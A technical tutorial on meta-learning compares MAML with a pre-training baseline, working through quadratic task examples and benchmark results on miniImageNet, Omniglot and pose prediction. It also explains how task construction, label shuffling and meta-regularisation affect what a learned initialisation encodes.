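# Meta-learning and task distributions: how benchmark construction determines what a learned initialisation has learned

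## Few-shot tasks, meta-learning and the pre-training baseline

In meta-learning, a model trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from very few examples. The standard test is few-shot image classification, in which the model receives one or five labelled pictures of each of several unfamiliar kinds of object and then has to sort new pictures among them. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a benchmark for this task called miniImageNet, and researchers used it to compare many specialised methods over the following years. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) and *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a plain image classifier, trained on the same images and with a new last layer fitted to each new problem, rivalled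 or beat the specialised methods.

This is odd, because meta-learning is designed to give a model practice at learning from few examples, and a plain classifier gets none. Perhaps the practice helps little. Or perhaps the benchmark tasks require little beyond good visual features, which plain training also provides, and the result would be different on other tasks. To decide between these explanations, we need to specify what the tasks are and what each method does with them.

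### Cutting a task from a dataset

A task is a small learning problem with its own examples to learn from, called the support set, and its own test items, called the query set. An n-way k-shot task is a classification task with n classes and k labelled support examples per class.

miniImageNet supplies the raw material for such tasks: 100 classes from the large ImageNet collection, with 600 small colour images in each. The usual split gives 64 classes to training, 16 to validation (the choice of settings) and 20 to testing. To make a 5-way 1-shot training task, a program draws five of the 64 classes at random. Say it draws dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone, an example from Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*. It numbers them 1 to 5 in that order and takes one image of each, which makes a support set of five. Then it takes further images of the same five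 classes for the query set. Chen and colleagues take 16 per class, so the model has five labelled images to learn from and eighty to sort. Guessing gets 20% of them right.

Each number identifies a class only within its own task. In the next task the classes might be airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin, and the right answer for a frog changes from 3 to 2. The model therefore can't determine the answer from the picture alone and has to use the support set. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls such tasks mutually exclusive, meaning that no single fixed function can solve all of them.

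The task distribution is the rule or source from which a benchmark's tasks come. For miniImageNet it is roughly "any five different training classes, in any order, all equally likely". Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, count the possibilities as 64!/59!, that is

$$64 \times 63 \times 62 \times 61 \times 60 = 914{,}941{,}440.$$

The roughly 915 million tasks come from only about 7.6 million distinct sets of five classes, since each set can be numbered in 120 different orders. All of them use the same 64 classes and the same 38,400 images. Meta-training, the stage of training across many tasks, samples a small fraction of these tasks; Chen and colleagues use 60,000 in the 1-shot case. Each class appears in roughly 4,700 of those, so almost every task is new but made up of classes the network has seen many times. A network that can already tell all 64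 classes apart only has to learn which number goes with which class in each task. Meta-testing, the evaluation on tasks held back from training, is harder because its 20 classes are new.

### MAML: training a starting point

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the meta-learning method that matters most here. MAML trains an initialisation, which is the set of parameter values from which a model starts to learn a new task. Adaptation means any change in a model's behaviour that a new task's support set produces. In MAML, it consists of a few ordinary gradient steps.

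Write $\theta$ for the initialisation, and $L_{S_i}$ and $L_{Q_i}$ for the loss (a measure of error) on the support and query sets of task $i$. With one gradient step of size $\alpha$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta).$$

Training runs as two nested loops:

1. Start from random $\theta$ and draw a batch of tasks.
2. In the inner loop, make a separate copy of $\theta$ for each task and take one or a few gradient steps on that task's support set. This gives the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$.
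3. Compute the loss of each adapted copy on its own query set.
4. In the outer loop, move $\theta$ itself in the direction that lowers the sum of those query losses, with a second step size $\beta$. Discard the copies and draw new tasks.

Only the inner loop runs at meta-testing. The objective depends only on how well the model performs after a few gradient steps from $\theta$, not on its performance before adaptation.

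Step 4 is expensive, because $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$ through a gradient, and differentiating a gradient brings in second derivatives. By the chain rule, one task contributes

$$\left(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_{S_i}(\theta)\right) \nabla L_{Q_i}(\theta_i').$$

First-order MAML replaces the bracket with the identity matrix $I$. It still adapts a copy of the parameters and measures the query gradient at the adapted values, but then applies that gradient directly to $\theta$. This reduced accuracy less than Finn and colleagues expected, from 48.70% to 48.07% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, with a margin of error of nearly two points on each figure. It was also about a third faster.

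How far is this from ordinary training? Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, answer with a series expansion for small step sizes. For one inner step, the average MAML gradient is

$$A - 2\alpha B + O(\alpha^2).$$

Here $A$ is the gradient that a single model would follow if it trained on all the tasks at once with no adaptation, and $B$ is the meta-learning term. Because $B$ enters with a minus sign, a descent step moves the parameters along $B$, which makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions. A step on one batch then also lowers the loss on the other, as generalising from a support set to a query set requires. First-order MAML has the same two terms, with $\alpha$ in place of $2\alpha$. MAML thus combines a form of pooled training with a correction that grows with the step size and the number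 of inner steps.

### The pre-training baseline

The rival procedure drops the tasks altogether during training. In the version that Tian and colleagues use, it goes as follows:

1. Pool the images of all the training tasks and give every class one permanent label. For miniImageNet this makes a single 64-way problem.
2. Train one network on it with the usual classification loss.
3. Remove the last layer and freeze the rest. The network now turns an image into a list of numbers, its features.
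4. For each new task, compute the features of the support images and fit a fresh linear classifier (regularised logistic regression) to them. Classify the query images with it, then throw it away.

Their twelve-layer network, ResNet-12, outputs 640 features, so a 5-way classifier has 3,205 parameters to fit from as few as five labelled images. This can work only if the features already place images of a new class close together. Chen and colleagues do the same but fit the new layer with 100 rounds of gradient descent, and other variants fine-tune the whole network.

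The pre-training baseline depends on permanent labels more than it may seem to. A model trained on the tasks' own labels without adapting would see frogs labelled 3 in one task and 2 in another, and its best fixed answer would be to give every number a probability of one fifth. Raghu and colleagues report that multitask training with no task-specific component gave worse features than a random network. The pre-training baseline avoids this problem because its labels identify the same class across tasks, but not every family of tasks has such labels.

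### Where a gain can come from

When one method scores higher than the other, the difference may come from the algorithm, the task distribution, or some condition that the experimenters did not keep equal.

Crediting the algorithm for a result means claiming that training for performance after adaptation produces a better starting point than training for plain accuracy, or the reverse. Supporting that claim requires comparing the two with the same data, network and tuning. It also requires more than one family of tasks, since a win on a single benchmark may be due to something specific to that benchmark.

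Sine-wave regression shows how much the task distribution can affect a comparison between meta-learning and pre-training. In a test that Finn and colleagues devised and Nichol and colleagues adapted, each task is a sine curve with its own amplitude and phase, and the model has to predict the whole curve from a few points. In the adapted version the phase is uniform over a full cycle, so the curves average to zero at every input, and the best a model trained on all the tasks together can do is output zero everywhere. The tasks also have no permanent labels that pre-training could learn from instead. MAML's initialisation also outputs roughly zero, but a few gradient steps turn it into the right curve. Finn and colleagues found the same failure of pre-training in their original version and attributed it to the contradictory outputs of the training tasks. MAML does outperform pre-training here,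 but on tasks whose construction prevents pre-training from working.

A smaller change to the training tasks can also change a score. Chen and colleagues trained Prototypical Networks, a method that assigns an image to the class with the nearest average features, once on 5-way tasks and once on 30-way tasks built from the same miniImageNet classes. Accuracy on 5-way 1-shot test tasks rose from 44.4% with 5-way training to 47.7% with 30-way training. The algorithm and network were the same in both runs, though a 30-way task also puts more images into each training step.

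Unequal conditions probably explain a good deal of the differences between published results. Before 2019, published figures for the baseline came from training without data augmentation (cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images). When Chen and colleagues added it, their 5-way 5-shot baseline rose from 54.5% to 62.5%, level with their own run of MAML. Unequal conditions can also favour pre-training. The results table of Tian and colleagues compares their ResNet-12 with a MAML score from a much smaller network with 32 filters per layer. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, therefore insist on using the same architecture and optimiser for both methods and training both to convergence.

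Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, object that the pre-training baseline needs more annotation than meta-learning, because assigning an image to one of 64 classes takes more information than assigning it to one of five. They measure the annotation needed to label $m$ images among $C$ equally common classes as $m \log C$, so a 64-way label counts for about 2.6 times as much as a 5-way one. The objection is strongest where annotators label each small task separately. On miniImageNet, constructing the tasks requires all 64 class labels anyway.

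### What a trained initialisation might contain

Even when an initialisation outperforms others in a fair comparison, the result does not establish what its parameters encode. The claim that it "has learned" something could mean at least four things, each of which leads to different predictions.

A learned initialisation could hold reusable features, so that a new task needs only a new last layer. Raghu and colleagues tested this by training a network with MAML and then, at meta-testing, blocking adaptation in every layer except the last. Accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% in the 1-shot case and from 63.1% to 61.0% in the 5-shot case. Almost all of the useful adaptation happened in the last layer, which has to change anyway because the class numbering changes between tasks.

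In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined each of three starting points with different ways of adapting it, again on miniImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Starting point | No adaptation | Five gradient steps | New last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.3 | 34.2 | 40.2 |
| MAML | 20.0 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| Pre-trained | 15.0 | 25.1 | 60.1 |

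With a new last layer, MAML and pre-training score about the same, which is consistent with both providing about equally useful features. A random network with a new last layer reaches 40%, so training the features adds only about 20 points here, even though the trained networks score about 40 points above guessing. Features alone don't explain the middle column, where five gradient steps work well from MAML's starting point but hardly at all from the pre-trained one. MAML's parameters seem to suit the kind of adaptation they were trained for. Feature reuse may also be a poor strategy when the test images come from a different dataset. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results in which BOIL, a variant that adapts every layer except the last, beats MAML in that setting.

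The initialisation may instead hold a fixed solution to the training tasks. In the extreme case, as Yin and colleagues define it, the prediction is independent of the support set given the query item and the trained parameters. A simple test is to swap the support set while keeping the query item and see whether the prediction changes. Shuffling the class numbering between tasks makes a fixed solution useless on miniImageNet, but many task families have no such protection.

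The initialisation could also act as a prior over tasks, a starting guess that reflects which solutions were common in training and has less influence as examples accumulate. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant et al., 2018) shows that this holds exactly for linear regression with squared error. A few gradient steps from $\theta$ give the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$, whose width depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs. For example, when estimating a single number with one step of size 0.1, the estimate is 90% starting value and 10% data after one example, and 50% of each after five. The correspondence is looser for deep networks. If the initialisation does act as a prior, adaptation should favour solutions that were frequent in training, strongly with few examples and less with more.

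The most ambitious reading is that the initialisation supports a learning procedure that also works outside the training family. Finn and colleagues report that after MAML training on sine waves, a model given points from only half of the input range still fits the other half correctly. A prior over sine waves would also produce this result. Points from a square wave would separate the two readings, since a prior over sine waves would bend the fit towards a sine while a general procedure would follow the points. High accuracy on any number of sine waves could not separate them. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that their own method would not work on test tasks far from the training tasks.

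## Two quadratic tasks: when the two methods give different starting points

Pre-training fails completely on sine-wave tasks, so these tasks show little about how the two methods differ when both work. To study that difference, we can use tasks with a single parameter, where a short calculation gives both starting points.

Let task $i$ have the loss

$$L_i(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} a_i (\theta - c_i)^2.$$

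Here $c_i$ is the optimum and $a_i$ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of the optimum. Linear regression on one input has this form, where $c_i$ is the true slope and $a_i$ is the average squared input. Pooled training minimises the sum of these losses and uses the result as the starting point for each new task. This is the simplest form of the pre-training baseline, because there is no last layer to replace.

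### The calculation

For pooled training, setting the derivative of the summed loss to zero gives

$$\theta_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i},$$

an average of the optima in which each counts in proportion to its curvature.

MAML minimises the loss after a gradient step. One step of size $\alpha$ moves $\theta$ to $\theta - \alpha a_i(\theta - c_i)$, which multiplies the distance to the optimum by $1 - \alpha a_i$. The loss after the step is therefore

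$$\tfrac{1}{2} a_i (1 - \alpha a_i)^2 (\theta - c_i)^2.$$

This is another quadratic with the same optimum, so the MAML solution is also an average of the optima, with weights $a_i(1-\alpha a_i)^2$ instead of $a_i$.

The shallow task has $a=1$ and $c=0$, the steep task has $a=3$ and $c=1$, and $\alpha = 0.3$. The pooled weights are 1 and 3, so pooled training gives a starting point of 0.75. The MAML weights are $1 \times 0.7^2 = 0.49$ and $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$, so MAML gives a starting point of $0.03/0.52 \approx 0.058$.

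| Method | Start | Mean loss before the step | Mean loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.069 |
| MAML | 0.058 | 0.667 | 0.007 |

MAML's starting point is more than three times worse than the other method's before adaptation, but about ten times better after it. One gradient step covers 90% of the distance to the steep task's optimum but only 30% of the distance to the shallow task's. MAML starts close to the shallow optimum because most of the error from starting far from it would remain after the step, whereas little of the error on the steep task does.

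If both curvatures are 2 and the optima and step size stay the same, the pooled weights are 2 and 2, the MAML weights are 0.32 and 0.32, and both methods start at 0.5, with a mean loss of 0.04 after the step. MAML loses its advantage even though the algorithm hasn't changed. *Online Meta-Learning* (2019) shows that, for quadratic losses with any number of parameters, the two solutions coincide when all tasks have the same curvature matrix. They also coincide when all tasks have the same optimum. The solutions can therefore differ only when the tasks differ both in their optima and in how fast a gradient step approaches them.

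Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019) explain in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* that pooled training ends up near the optima of the more probable tasks, while MAML ends up near the optima of tasks that are both probable and hard for gradient descent. Which tasks are hard depends on the step size. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one step does little for either task. MAML starts at 0.64, and its loss after the step is 0.131, compared with 0.137 for pooled training. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the step overshoots the steep task's optimum and lands half the original distance away on the other side. It also halves the distance to the shallow task's optimum, so MAML starts at 0.75, the same point as pooled training.

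First-order MAML, which saves computation by omitting second derivatives, gives a starting point between those of the other two methods. Its weights are $a_i(1-\alpha a_i)$, or 0.7 and 0.3 in the original example, so it starts at 0.3 and has a loss of 0.015 after the step. Fallah and colleagues prove that omitting second derivatives generally leaves an error of this kind, which grows with the step size and with how much the tasks' gradients differ.

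### Many tasks, and few examples of each

*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) extends the calculation to linear regression with $d$ parameters. It assumes that each task has Gaussian inputs with a task-specific covariance and labels generated by a true linear rule plus noise, and that the model adapts with one gradient step on $m$ support examples. It compares the solutions the two methods would reach with unlimited training data. The input covariance is the curvature here, so a hard task is one whose inputs vary little.

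In their main case, half the tasks are easy, with curvature $\rho_E$, and half are hard, with a smaller curvature $\rho_H$. The step size is $1/\rho_E$. Let $R$ be the distance between the centres of the easy and the hard optima, measured per coordinate, and $r_H$ the variance of the hard optima around their own centre. The excess loss after adaptation, meaning the loss above the best achievable on each task, then satisfies

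$$\frac{\text{excess loss from the pooled start}}{\text{excess loss from the MAML start}} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}.$$

MAML gains most when the hard tasks' optima are close together and far from the easy tasks' optima. If the hard optima are scattered, no single starting point is near them all. The spread of the easy optima barely matters, since one step nearly solves an easy task from any starting point. The approximation omits a factor between ¼ and 1 in front of $R^2/r_H$, so the true gain can be noticeably smaller.

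The formula holds only if

$$\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\left(1 - \frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\right)^2 \gg \frac{d}{m}.$$

This rules out equal curvatures and hard tasks with almost no curvature, where every predictor has a negligible loss and the task has little effect on either method. The left side never exceeds 4/27, so $m$ must be much larger than about $7d$. Few-shot tasks fall far short of that if $d$ counts a network's parameters, although Collins and colleagues point out that the effective dimension of a realistic problem may be far lower.

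The number of examples matters because a gradient from a small support set is noisy. In the theory of Collins and colleagues, this noise adds $(d+1)\alpha^2 a^3/m$ to each task's MAML weight. Because $a$ is cubed, most of the added weight goes to steep tasks, where a badly estimated step can move the parameter far off target. Applying this to the original two tasks, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and label noise left out of the losses, gives the following.

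| Support examples | MAML start | Mean loss after the step, pooled start | Mean loss after the step, MAML start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.171 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

With five examples, the tenfold advantage shrinks to about 4%. With one example, MAML starts even closer to the steep task than pooled training does, which is the reverse of the exact-gradient result. So the rule that MAML favours slow tasks is least reliable at the sample sizes that few-shot benchmarks are designed to test.

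The evidence is weaker for networks. Collins and colleagues prove a related result for a two-layer network with two tasks. At a stationary point of the MAML objective, the hard task has the smaller gradient, whereas pooled training leaves the two gradients equal in size. The proof covers only a region close to both tasks' solutions.

Collins and colleagues also ran image experiments on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They called a 5-way 1-shot task easy if its characters came from five different alphabets and hard if they all came from one. With five hard alphabets for training and five for testing, MAML reached 81.2% on hard test tasks. With one for training and one for testing, Sanskrit and Bengali, it reached 95.4%, while pooled training stayed between 45% and 49% throughout. This fits the prediction about closely packed hard tasks, but they assumed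 this packing without measuring it. Their pooled-training baseline is MAML with the inner loop removed, so it lacks permanent class labels, and it reached only about 70% even on easy tasks from its own training alphabets.

A second experiment used FS-CIFAR100, a few-shot dataset of small photographs, with 2-way 10-shot tasks as the easy tasks and 20-way 1-shot tasks as the hard ones. When half the training tasks were hard, MAML beat pooled training on new classes by 9.3 points on hard tasks and a similar 7.8 on easy ones. When only 1% were hard, the gain on hard tasks fell to 3.6 points, so the mix of training tasks affected the result, as the theory predicts.

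### What the better starting point costs

So far we have assumed that both methods find their best solutions exactly. Gao and Sener (2020), in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, consider a fixed budget of data and computation and separate two kinds of error. Modelling error is the loss that remains at a method's ideal solution, and it is lower for MAML because MAML's objective includes the adaptation step. Optimisation error is the distance between that ideal solution and the one the method reaches within the budget, and it is smaller for pooled training.

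For linear regression, the analysis assumes bounded curvatures and parameters, and inputs without heavy tails. Both methods' errors then shrink with the square root of the number of tasks and of the number of examples per task, but the bound for MAML has larger constants. One reason is that the MAML objective can be flatter. In the two-task example its average curvature is 0.26, compared with 2 for the pooled objective, so the same gradient error shifts MAML's solution almost eight times as far. MAML also usually uses half of each task's examples for the inner step, which leaves fewer for the outer step.

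For general smooth losses, Gao and Sener compare known guarantees for reaching a point where the gradient is smaller than $\epsilon$. Pooled training needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples and MAML needs $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the first by 16 and the second by 64. These are upper bounds, and actual training may need far fewer samples. *Sharp-MAML* (2022) illustrates the difficulty on CIFAR-100 images, where the MAML loss for a single task has more local minima than the ordinary loss for the same task.

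Gao and Sener then simulated one-parameter regression in which each task's optimum, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, is also its curvature, so curvature varies widely across tasks. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the ideal starting point is 1.33 for pooled training and 0.80 for MAML. MAML almost always had the lower loss after adaptation when there were many tasks and many examples, but pooled training often did better when there were few of either, even though this family of tasks suits MAML.

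The pattern was similar in eight simulated robot-control benchmarks, where both methods used the same number of simulator steps. Pooled training did better or about as well in five. MAML did better in two, given enough training data, and the lead switched back and forth in the remaining one. With five random seeds per method, the error bars on the two most varied benchmarks were too wide to show which method was better.

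In *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, Bernacchia (2021) solves linear regression models in which the best inner step size during training is always negative, even though the best one at test time is positive. This can't happen in the exact two-task example, because training with the test-time step minimises the tested loss by definition. The difference presumably comes from having to estimate the starting point from limited data.

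### Limits of the example

The example allows a single adaptation step. With $K$ steps the MAML weights become $a_i(1-\alpha a_i)^{2K}$, which give the slow task even more weight, but the starting point matters less. Five steps from the pooled start reduce the mean loss to 0.004, lower than one step from MAML's start, so MAML's advantage here is useful only when few steps are available.

There are also no shared features to learn. The model is linear in fixed inputs, so the initialisation is a single number, a compromise between the two tasks' optima. MAML's starting value of 0.058 doesn't describe a typical task, since the optima average 0.5. On image benchmarks, the quality of the features may matter far more than where the initialisation sits relative to the task optima, and this calculation doesn't show which method learns better features.

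The rule about curvature applies only to adaptation by gradient steps on all parameters. *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains only a correction of limited rank, one that acts along a few directions. In the paper's linear model, every task has the same curvature. The tasks share one matrix, and each adds its own rank-$k$ term. Pooled training on $T$ tasks finds the shared matrix plus the average of the $T$ terms, as would one-step MAML. From there, a new task needs a correction of rank $k(T+1)$, which grows with the number of training tasks. With rank-1 terms and three training tasks, the correction must have rank 4, whereas rank 1 would be enough if adaptation started from the shared matrix. If training includes a separate low-rank correction for each task, the optimum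 of the new objective is exactly the shared matrix when there are three or more tasks.

Block and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter language model, which had to pick the right continuation of a conversation from 20 candidates. Each speaker's persona was one task. With rank-8 corrections, average accuracy on ten new personas was 45.8% after their training method and 41.5% after pooled training. They chose the best epoch using the same held-out data on which they report accuracy, which inflates both figures. With rank 16 in both training and adaptation, the gain was under one percentage point.

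## Omniglot and pose prediction: tasks solved without using their examples

In the two-task calculation, no single parameter value solved both tasks, so a model had to use each task's own examples. Few-shot benchmarks don't always require this. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, a method can score almost perfectly while hardly using the support labels. On a pose-prediction benchmark, where a model estimates how far an object has turned, a network can fit all the training tasks without using the support set, but it then fails on new objects.

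### Sorting characters without labels

*Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* (Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) presents eight handwritten Mongolian characters to be sorted into groups. Even people who can't read the script can do this easily, because they know roughly what makes two drawings the same character. The paper also presents figures that differ in shape, colour and border style, which have no correct grouping until labelled examples establish which property to group by.

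To find out how far the standard benchmarks resemble the Mongolian puzzle, they built Centroid Networks, a version of Prototypical Networks that hides the support labels at test time. Training still uses labels in the usual way. On a new 5-way 5-shot task, the method does the following:

1. Pass the 25 support images through the trained network to get a feature vector for each.
2. Group the vectors into five equal clusters, without labels, and compute the centre of each cluster.
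3. Match clusters to class numbers by choosing the pairing that agrees with the most true support labels.
4. Give each query image the number of its nearest cluster centre.

The clustering step, Sinkhorn K-means, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - c_j\rVert^2 - \gamma H(p)$$

over the centres $c_j$ and the weights $p_{ij}$, which specify how much of image $i$ belongs to cluster $j$. Each image has total weight $1/N$ and each cluster has total weight $1/K$, which keeps the clusters equal in size. The entropy term $H(p)$ rewards spreading an image over several clusters and makes the weights quick to compute.

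The table compares this with Prototypical Networks that use the same kind of network but are given the labels. All tasks are 5-shot, and 5-way unless marked. CUB is a dataset of bird photographs.

| Benchmark | Network | Accuracy with labels (%) | Accuracy without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 4-layer | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 4-layer | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| miniImageNet | ResNet-12 | 80.53 | 69.86 |
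| CUB, trained on other birds | 4-layer | 75.33 | 66.13 |
| CUB, trained on miniImageNet | 4-layer | 62.52 | 47.01 |

Hiding the labels lowers accuracy on Omniglot by less than one percentage point, so a score of 99.7% there is not evidence that a method learns from the labels, though it may well do so. On miniImageNet, hiding them lowers accuracy by about 11 points, but roughly four-fifths of the accuracy above chance remains.

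This is possible because a class means the same kind of thing in every task: a character in Omniglot, or a category of object in miniImageNet. Both benchmarks divide their classes between training and testing at random, so the test classes resemble the training classes. During training, a network can learn which differences separate two characters and which are only handwriting, and the same rule works for characters outside the training set. The rule does have to come from training, since ordinary K-means on the raw pixels put only 45.2% of images in the right cluster in 5-way Omniglot tasks.

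Even within Omniglot, the rule works less well on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues also tested it on alphabets absent from training, where each task was to sort all the characters of one alphabet, which had between 20 and 47. Clustering accuracy was 86.8%, compared with over 99% on the standard tasks.

### What the method still receives

Centroid Networks work "without labels", but they still use the support images and receive the number of classes and the number of images in each class. The class sizes may matter a great deal. In the same set-up, ordinary K-means, which receives the number of classes but not their sizes, reached 85.2% on 5-way Omniglot and 39.4% on miniImageNet, compared with 98.9% and 54.8% for the equal-size version. Huang and colleagues suggest that better convergence may also explain part of this difference.

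The matching step uses the true support labels. Some step of this kind is unavoidable, because the class numbers are random in every task and nothing in the images reveals them. We can calculate how much it gives away. There are 120 ways to pair five clusters with five numbers, so the choice of pairing supplies at most $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits. The number of ways to label 25 images with five per class is

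$$\frac{25!}{(5!)^5} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{14},$$

which is about 49 bits. Matching therefore supplies at most a seventh of the information in the labels. If the clusters are clean, one labelled image per class would do the same job. In a 1-shot task each image would be its own cluster and the matching would supply every label, so this test is informative only when there are several examples per class.

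### When the meaning of a class changes

The two CUB rows both test on birds with the same kind of network but differ in the training data. The gap between the scores with and without labels is 9 points after training on other bird species and 15.5 after training on miniImageNet. Learning to separate dogs from phones does little to teach a network to separate one sparrow species from another, so the largest differences it detects between two bird photographs may come from posture or background. Clustering follows the largest differences, even when they are unrelated to species. With labels, the method can still compute an average for each species, even if the species overlap.

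Huang and colleagues found larger gaps on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image datasets, and concluded that cross-domain benchmarks depend much more on test-time labels. Their results only partly support this, because the gap was already 17.7 points when they trained on ImageNet alone and tested on new ImageNet classes, with no change of domain. Meta-Dataset tasks also vary in how many classes and examples they contain, which may make clustering harder.

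A cleaner comparison is the share of accuracy with labels that remains without them, before and after a dataset is added to the training data. For aircraft, this share rose from 53% to 83%. It rose for all seven added datasets, though by only one or two percentage points for textures, and fell slightly for the three that were not added. Familiarity with the classes therefore reduces the need for labels, but by very different amounts across datasets.

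### Pose prediction: one function for every training task

A model that ignores the support set can't succeed on the test tasks in the pose benchmark of Yin and colleagues. They took 65 three-dimensional models of objects such as aeroplanes and sofas, and rendered 100 grey images of each at random angles on a table. Each object is one task, with 15 support and 15 query images. The label is the angle between the object's direction in the image and a reference direction specific to that object, scaled so that a full turn is 10. The benchmark uses 50 objects for training and 15 for testing.

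The image doesn't show the reference direction. For a new object, the query image alone therefore can't determine the answer. One labelled image could be enough in principle, because the model could measure the rotation between the two views. But with only 50 training objects, a network can instead learn

$$f(x) = a(x) - r_{o(x)},$$

where $o(x)$ is the object in image $x$, $a(x)$ is the direction it faces, and $r_o$ is a stored reference direction for object $o$. This one function solves all 50 training tasks, so the tasks are not mutually exclusive. Yin and colleagues call the resulting failure memorisation. In the extreme case, the prediction $\hat{y}$ ignores the support set $S$ altogether:

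$$I(\hat{y}; S \mid x, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A memorising model can still be accurate on new images of the training objects, which distinguishes this failure from ordinary overfitting.

MAML's inner loop doesn't prevent memorisation. If $\theta$ already solves the training tasks, the support loss and its gradient are close to zero, so adaptation barely changes $\theta$. The query loss is also close to zero, so the outer loop has little to correct. Training therefore does little to prepare $\theta$ for the gradient steps that a new object requires. Yin and colleagues found that memorising runs had lower training error than runs that learned to adapt, so choosing the run with the lowest training error would select one that had memorised.

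A conditional neural process (CNP) uses one network to summarise the support set as a list of numbers and a second network to predict from that summary and the query image. It takes no gradient steps on a new task, so if the second network learns to ignore the summary, the support set cannot affect the prediction. The CNP's mean squared error on new objects was 8.48. Always answering 5, the middle of the scale, would give about $100/12 \approx 8.33$ if the angles are uniformly distributed, so the CNP was no better than a constant. MAML's error was 5.39, and the pre-training baseline, which fine-tunes after pooled training, had an error of 7.33.

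### How shuffling labels prevents memorisation

Standard image benchmarks avoid this problem by renumbering the classes randomly in each task, so memorising a class's number doesn't help. Yin and colleagues removed this shuffling from 20-way Omniglot. They gave each of the 1,200 training characters a permanent number from 1 to 20, and built each task from one character per number. MAML learned these assignments, and in the 1-shot case its accuracy on training tasks was 99.2% before any adaptation, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy on new characters was 7.8% after adaptation.

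The same drawings allow two different shortcuts, depending on how the tasks number their classes. When the numbering is shuffled, a network can learn what makes two drawings the same character. This also works for new characters, which is why Centroid Networks do so well. When the numbering is permanent, a network can memorise each training character's number, but that doesn't help with a new character, whose number is arbitrary. Experimenters can detect this memorisation from test accuracy, but they have to hide the support labels to tell whether a network can group drawings without them.

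Ordinary task construction also mixes the classes into new groups, and this could be the source of the benefit. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) separated the two effects on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. With fixed groups of five classes in a fixed order, MAML reached 30.2% accuracy. Shuffling the class numbers within those groups raised accuracy to 42.7%, and drawing new groups for each task raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the numbering. Prototypical Networks, whose predictions don't depend on how the classes are numbered, scored 32.5% with or without shuffling and 37.2% with new groups.

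Rajendran and colleagues also found that MAML could fail in two ways on the fixed tasks, depending on the random seed. Some runs memorised, while others used the support set on the training tasks but still did poorly on new ones, a failure the researchers call learner overfitting. Both failures produce low test scores, but accuracy before adaptation distinguishes them because it is high only in the memorising runs.

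Shuffling labels isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues describe a system that suggests medication from a patient's symptoms, where each patient is a task and the support set is the patient's record of earlier responses. Assigning drugs to symptoms at random would destroy the relationship the system has to learn. Pose prediction has no class numbers to shuffle because its target is a single angle. Robot-control tasks that a policy can identify at sight carry a similar risk of being solved without their examples.

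### Penalising stored information

For these cases, Yin and colleagues propose meta-regularisation, which limits how much information the network can store about its training tasks. A function that stores 50 reference directions needs more information in its weights than one that works out the direction from the support set. If training penalises stored information, it should favour the function that uses the support set.

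They divide the network into layers that stay fixed during adaptation and layers that adapt. In the fixed layers, each weight becomes a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Training draws weights from these distributions and minimises

$$\text{query loss} + \beta \sum_w \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_w^2 + \sigma_w^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_w^2\right).$$

The sum measures how far the distributions are from standard Gaussian noise. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the sum and stores no information, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 adds about 4.1. The penalty doesn't apply to the layers that adapt, so it doesn't limit how much information they can take from the support set. If $\beta$ is too small, the network still memorises, and if it is too large, the network can't store enough information to interpret the images.

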